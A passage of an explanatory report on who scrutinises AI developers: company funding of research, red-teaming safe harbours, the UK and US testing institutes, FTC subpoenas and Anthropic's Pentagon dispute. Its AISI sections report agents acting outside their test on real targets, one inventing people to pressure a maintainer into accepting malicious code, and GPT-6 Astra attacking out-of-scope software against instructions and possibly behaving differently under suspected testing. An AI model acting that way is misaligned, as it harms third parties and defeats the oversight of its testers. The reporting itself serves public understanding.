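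OpenAI also controlled when Epoch could name it as the sponsor. Epoch had asked for permission to do so before announcing FrontierMath in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In the weeks between, journalists described FrontierMath as a test that AI companies could not train on, which made OpenAI's record on it look more impressive. It is unknown whether OpenAI intended this.

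The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email to keep the test secret, while a company whose involvement they didn't know about could read most of it. Had they known, some might have refused to take part or asked for more money. Epoch deprived them of that choice, whether or not any score was false.

Secrecy also makes a test's errors harder to catch, because outsiders who cannot see a problem cannot notice that its official answer is wrong. If Epoch wrongly marked a correct answer from a Google model as a mistake, Google had no easy way to find out, whereas OpenAI could inspect most of the problems itself. There is no evidence that OpenAI spotted the errors and kept quiet. Some secrecy is unavoidable in a test like this, so who owns it matters more than it would if everyone could read the questions.

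Epoch could reasonably say that FrontierMath might not exist without OpenAI. One forum member estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and several potential funders had come before OpenAI. Epoch now states on its page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. If Epoch had included that statement in its November announcement, most of the complaints would have been much weaker.

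### How much university research companies fund

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It includes the best-known count of AI academics who have taken company money. The Abdallas searched the public CVs and websites of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could identify had received money from a large technology company at some point.

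That finding describes four elite universities several years ago. The study could not determine everyone's funding, and it counted a small award from long ago the same as a large current grant. It also did not test whether the money changed anyone's findings. Medical researchers have studied that question much more thoroughly for drug company funding.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle, Ruas and Gipp, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2 per cent in 2015 to more than 11 per cent in 2020. Industry-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another.

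The two counts do not conflict, because a professor with one company grant may write dozens of papers with other funding. The second count relies on recorded funding, so it would miss a sponsor that authors did not name, as in the early versions of the FrontierMath paper. It is also a poor measure of free computing time or early access to a model. High citation rates may reflect good work, but they mean company-funded research has more influence on the field than its share of papers suggests.

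After Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell, some academics stopped taking its money. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant, and a conference on fairness in technology dropped Google as a sponsor. Turning down the money would have been harder for a researcher with few other grants.

### Testing a model without the developer's permission

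Academics who take no company money may still need a company's models. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers often have to bypass them to test whether they work. The developer can then suspend the researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

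A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over its articles, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms. The Times replied that it had only looked for evidence of copying. The newspaper could afford to make that argument in court, but a doctoral student facing the same accusation might abandon the project.

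Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under their legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. An independent body, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

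The second promise is important because a suspension can end a study even if nobody goes to court. It is also harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may send the same request for help with a weapon, and the criminal can claim to be doing research. Advance approval by someone outside the company would help to tell them apart without letting the developer choose only friendly critics.

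In 2025 Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at every large developer, and a coordination centre to pass reports to all affected companies. Software security has worked in a similar way for years. Sharing reports is particularly important in AI because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others.

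Developers have adopted parts of this. Several protect people who report ordinary security holes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards against biological weapons. But OpenAI chose the participants in its 2025 biology programme and made them sign nondisclosure agreements, so it kept control of publication. Google's AI bug bounty of October 2025 excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and asks users to report them through the product instead. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt.

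American law gives AI researchers little protection. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI red teaming from the law against breaking digital locks. It judged that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

### What tenure protects

A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious reasons, such as misconduct or a financial crisis. Bender had tenure when Google objected to "Stochastic Parrots". She gave MIT Technology Review a copy of the draft and discussed it on the record, but asked the magazine not to name her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. She said the episode showed the value of academic freedom.

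Tenure protects a professor's job but not the staff and funding a project needs. Doctoral students and research staff work on temporary contracts, often paid for by grants that need renewing. Joan Donovan led a well-known project on online misinformation at Harvard without a faculty post, and the university wound it down. She accused Harvard of bowing to Meta's influence after the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive and his wife, pledged $500 million for an AI institute there. Harvard denied this and said its rules required a faculty member to lead such projects. Whichever account is right, a tenured professor would have been much harder to remove.

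Tenure also doesn't give anyone a right to a company's data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including professor Damon McCoy, who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had agreed to share. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission publicly rejected that explanation. McCoy kept his job, but the university could not restore his access.

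Academics also lack computing power. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department can match. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study the most advanced models, although some company employees have little more access than academics do. A tenured critic can still examine published claims, as Bender did, or test models that anyone can download. But checking a developer's statement about an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation or a public authority with the power to compel that cooperation.

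## Government testers and investigators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading developers' unreleased models, which most academics cannot access. Taxpayers, rather than developers, fund the work. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it belongs to a government that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

### A tester inside a ministry

Rishi Sunak's government created what became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, with an initial £100 million. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister whose department also promotes the British AI industry. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate in June, the government is putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware.

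Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung worked on both aims, as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited her with building up AISI and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Nothing suggests that her dual role changed a test result. But an alarming report about a developer's model could harm talks with that developer about its next British data centre, and an official responsible for both would have to weigh the report against the talks.

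Developers give AISI access voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit. Access has improved since then. A minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

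The US government could also cut off a British tester's access, even if the developer wanted the tests to continue. In the same debate, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block both models for anyone who was not a US citizen. The restrictions were temporary, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

Ministers have been reluctant to give AISI legal powers. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). It gave the Lords a similar answer that October (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

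AISI does not appear to have published a rule on who approves its reports. Because it is part of a ministry, it could hardly publish a report that its minister had forbidden. The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending, has much stronger protection. Its head decides what to investigate, reports to Parliament, and can be removed only by a vote of both Houses.

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) has found AISI hard to reach. It wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September 2026 that AISI had only that week confirmed a meeting requested in July. AISI was dealing with a serious incident of its own for part of that time, which may explain the delay.

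### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been comparing two simulated networks by setting seven AI models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in all. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

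AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. One Mythos agent took most of the 19 in a single sustained effort, so the totals are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but Scientific American reported that the institute considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

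AISI also criticised itself. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

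Those admissions help the developers, because customers do not get the models in this configuration. The report quotes no response from Anthropic or OpenAI, though AISI says it is investigating the incident with both.

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Google took about seven weeks to disclose its Gemini break-ins, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. AISI had less choice about disclosing than Google did, because members of the public had seen the agent's messages and it needed help from GitHub, the website where much of this took place, to remove what the agent had left behind. But AISI did not have to say which company's model had done what.

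AISI said it intended METR to review the incident independently. AISI is one of METR's donors, so a review should mention the connection.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI then used lessons from earlier incidents to design a simulation with no connection to live systems. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there before its release, again with the cyber classifiers off. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra had completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5.

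Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out everything except a listed set of local systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had concluded that the reply probably wasn't written by a person.

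AISI said the main weakness of its results was that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of it. A model may attack more freely if it takes its surroundings to be simulated, or behave better if it suspects a test.

OpenAI gave a more favourable picture when it released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that Astra broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, serious misbehaviour was roughly half as common in Astra as in Sol when OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work. In AISI's simulation, attacks were more than four times as common in Astra as in Sol. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better on everyday tasks and worse on hard hacking problems. An outside tester is useful here mainly because it can choose a test that the developer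 did not run.

On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Neither Help Net Security nor Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports a reply from OpenAI to AISI's figures. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 became public on the same day as those figures, but OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests.

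Timing also limited what AISI's work could achieve. OpenAI began selling Astra more than three weeks before AISI published the 29.2 per cent figure. Some findings had come out sooner, since the forum post quotes an AISI result of up to 12 per cent from tests with ambiguous instructions. AISI could not have delayed the release in any case.

OpenAI did respond to a later AISI test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. It said that the public version has stricter limits and that customers must pass a separate check to use its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. AISI disclosed that a setup error had started the models further inside the network than it intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest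 cybersecurity simulation*. A developer can accept a result like this more easily than evidence that a model ignores instructions, because it also shows customers how capable the model is.

### The American institute and the order to stop publishing

Under President Biden, the United States set up a similar body, the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included protecting American companies from foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. That task would put CAISI in an awkward position if its own tests supported the foreign regulators' concerns.

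Britain had dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name four months earlier. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told MPs that the new name, AI Security Institute, better reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In both countries, a change of political priorities altered what the testers looked for without anyone having to interfere with a result.

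CAISI is also small. It received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. President Trump's science adviser told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more in industry.

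It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, which was then disputing the military use of its models with the Pentagon. The department told The Daily Signal only that it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still joining (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

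His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. An official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the standards agency, then took over as acting director.

Some of CAISI's most useful findings have not embarrassed developers. In 2025 it discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI itself reported this as an example of successful cooperation. CAISI also publishes comparisons of whole models. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes one that covers the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

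In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, and that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. On 30 June the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross about the reports, noting that an executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability.

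Some of CAISI's work still reached the public despite the reported ban. On 23 July, the AI Security Institute released a joint assessment with CAISI, according to the institute's list of publications. The assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. One report isn't enough to show a pattern, but it would be worrying if the public heard from CAISI only when its findings were favorable to American companies.

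Governments have good reason to classify some of this work, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But that does not justify hiding the conclusion, since AISI was able to report how often Astra attacked without explaining how to carry out an attack.

### Scale AI and Meta

A government can also appoint a private company to do its testing. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, which announced that the two would develop tests together. Developers could have Scale test their models once, then decide whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. In its announcement, Scale distinguished governments, which would create the benchmarks, from the "independent entities" that would do the testing.

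Scale was never entirely independent of developers, since it made much of its money preparing training data for them. In June 2025 Meta, itself an AI developer, paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Summer Yue, the research director quoted in Scale's February announcement, later worked on AI safety at Meta.

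Scale remained a separate company and said it would stay independent, but OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their work with it. That is understandable, since neither would want a company half owned by a rival to examine its unreleased models. Even if Scale had kept testing honestly, it could have been useless as a common tester, because the role required the trust of competing AI companies.

Scale's shareholders accepted a good offer, without pressure from officials or bribes from clients. Goodfire turned down a similar offer from OpenAI, but a government should not have to rely on an evaluator's owners refusing several billion dollars. Its contract could end the evaluator's appointment, and require the evaluator to return confidential material, if a developer buys a large stake in the evaluator.

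### What a subpoena adds

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing material to the list and says that the FTC plans to seek testimony from top executives. The agency was to send demands next to outside organisations, which could include evaluators such as METR.

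Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection laws. The California Department of Justice also subpoenaed the company as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses, or that answers a formal request with misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

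| Body | How it gets evidence | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Developers' consent | Publish findings and advise ministers |
| CAISI | Developers' consent | Advise other agencies; its freedom to publish is in doubt |
| FTC | Demands that a court can enforce | Sue, or agree a binding settlement |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas under state law | Sue for penalties and court orders |
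| EU AI Office | Formal requests and its own evaluations | Fine a developer, order changes or restrict a model |

When OpenAI gave METR and Redwood an incomplete set of transcripts, the two groups could only warn readers that some were missing. The FTC could ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest, and executives who lied under oath would risk prosecution. But a government agency can use such powers only to enforce the laws it is responsible for. The FTC can investigate whether OpenAI misled or harmed consumers, but it has a much weaker basis for investigating whether a new model design will make misbehaviour harder to detect two years from now.

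Using legal powers to compel evidence can also delay what the public learns. American law bars the FTC from releasing most of what it obtains this way, and the agency declined to comment on its investigation. Some of the evidence will come out in court if the FTC sues, perhaps years after the incident, but the public may see nothing if it closes the case quietly. The AI Office must also protect trade secrets. AISI, which has no such powers, told the public about its July incident within a week.

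A body that can fine a company no longer plays the jester's role, which depends on having no power to decide. Developers let AISI switch off their safeguards partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. They would show a prosecutor only what the law required. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow, and the risk of losing developers' cooperation is one reason the path is delicate. Britain could avoid this problem by making access a legal duty and leaving punishment to another body, much as American accident investigators can demand evidence but cannot fine an airline.

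Enforcement agencies are powerful too, so they need critics of their own. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now sits on a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget, is more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. The FTC may still investigate properly, but a company that wants the investigation to end could try persuading the White House. That approach would not work with California's attorney general, who is elected, or with EU regulators.

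### Officials who come from AI companies

Most of the people who understand advanced models best have worked for the companies that build them. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before she joined AISI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. A government that refused to hire such people would have to test models with staff who had no first-hand experience of how they are built.

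Officials also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after she left government. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October, a little over a year after he stopped being prime minister. He said he would give the money to charity. The committee that vets such appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

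None of these moves shows that anyone went easy on a future employer. Kelly's institute published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models with AISI in 2024, and nobody has pointed to a finding that it softened. The risk lies with current testers. A tester who earns a civil service salary and knows that Anthropic might offer several times as much has a reason to seem reasonable to the company, and may not notice how this affects a draft. Governments could reduce this risk by barring testers from judging a former employer for a year or two and making them wait before they join a company they have tested.

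Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reported objection behind his removal concerned only Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. A rule against conflicts of interest would have covered both companies. It could also have been less strict, letting him run CAISI while somebody else signed off its findings on their models.

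## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

The dispute that reportedly led to Collin Burns losing his job at CAISI began over two contract clauses, because Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon tried to stop its suppliers from doing any business with the company. Outside evaluators were judging Anthropic that same year, but in this dispute Anthropic was the critic, and it was criticizing a government that uses AI.

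### From a contract to a ban

The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded the two uses.

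In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

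On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military contracts. Hegseth also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

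Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. It gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

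### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

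| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and a designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, even without hostile intent |
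| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Failure to give Anthropic notice first | Unconstitutional | A harmless error |
| Result | A permanent order against the measures | Anthropic stays excluded from Pentagon contracts |

The difference between the laws partly explains this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law. The majority held that under the 2018 law Hegseth needed only a reasonable concern, and that courts should resolve ambiguity in the government's favour where national security is at stake. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required malicious intent too.

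The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

### The legal test for retaliation

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing people for protected speech, and it also protects companies that sell to the government. A person who claims retaliation in Lin's court must show three things:

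1. They engaged in protected speech or similar activity.
2. The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for that response.

The government can still win if it shows that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

Lin found protected speech in Amodei's published essay, press interviews and public statement about AI in war and surveillance. The government argued that this was only a contract negotiation, but she replied that negotiations can raise questions of great public concern. The government did not contest the second point. On motive, she relied largely on what officials had written. In his assessment, Michael treated Anthropic as a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

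The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the argument became public. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's warning. It argued instead that it no longer trusted Anthropic not to tamper with a future version.

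According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and that its advocacy of AI safety had nothing to do with the exclusion.

The chronology partly supports both courts. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing. But by the time of the threat, Amodei had already published his essay and spoken to The New York Times, and the dispute was in the news.

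The breadth of the measures is better evidence of motive. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would want Claude out of its own systems and perhaps out of its contractors' weapons, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a company that makes army boots could not use it for payroll. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the two posts and less certain for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed. However, the Pentagon also defended that exclusion largely with Michael's assessment, including its complaints about the press.

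### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the petition's warning of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

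For now, Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts and tell contractors to remove it from their work for the military. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. A defence contractor that wants to avoid trouble can choose another company's model regardless of Lin's ruling on free speech.

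### The case for the government

Voters elect the president and Congress, which makes the laws on war and surveillance, but they did not elect Amodei. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use puts its own judgement above that of officials the public can remove. Missile manufacturers do not choose targets, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

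Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders expected, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon would call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but even an offer of case-by-case exceptions would worry a commander.

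Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier staying in a critical military system while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic replies that a "lawful" use standard resolves little when the law is out of date. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But an agency can legally buy much personal data, and AI could combine records of people's movements, purchases and contacts into detailed profiles. Under a contract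 clause, the two sides would still have to argue about whether that counts as mass surveillance.

Congress is the right body to close that gap, because a clause in Anthropic's contract binds one supplier and lasts only as long as the contract. Still, the democratic argument mainly supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do and Amodei had offered to make easier. It may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons whose makers could not lawfully use it under Anthropic's terms. It does little to justify cutting Anthropic off from civilian agencies and companies' private business.

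### Anthropic as a critic

Anthropic could sustain a long fight because it had good lawyers and plenty of other customers, and the government still wanted its products. By mid-April White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of the dispute, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

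The ban could nevertheless have done serious damage. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A small contractor that sold only to the military might have gone bankrupt before Lin's final ruling, so it would have had a strong reason to sign whatever terms Hegseth offered.

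Anthropic knew a great deal about how Claude fails but very little about what the military did with it. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts or use technical means to enforce its restrictions. An Anthropic executive once asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael later cited the question as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Anthropic was therefore criticising what the Pentagon wanted permission to do, and it published no findings about what the Pentagon had done, which it probably could not have.

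Anthropic also had commercial reasons for where it drew its lines. A reputation for restraint can help an AI company recruit researchers and win cautious customers, and Anthropic wanted to keep its military business. Its permission for offensive cyber operations shows only that it was willing to sell Claude for them, not that they are harmless. And because Anthropic has no public mandate, it could drop both remaining restrictions in its next negotiation without asking anyone.

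Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk the day after its listing. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

### Rivals and supporters

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It published some of the wording, which allowed all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could weaken that protection by rewriting its policy, without changing the contract. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had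 looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He also opposed the designation of Anthropic.

In an internal message that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone. He had a commercial interest in thinking badly of a rival's contract, but he also knew better than most people how hard such safeguards are to enforce. If the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, that would suggest it objected more to Anthropic's conduct than to the limits. The published wording leaves it unclear whether the limits were similar, because OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected.

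Elon Musk's xAI had accepted that standard days earlier, Axios reported. Hegseth took advantage of this competition when he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. One developer's refusal gives the public little protection if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from another.

Some OpenAI and Google employees publicly supported Anthropic, even though their employers competed with it and wanted the government as a customer. In a brief filed in their personal capacities, they warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI.

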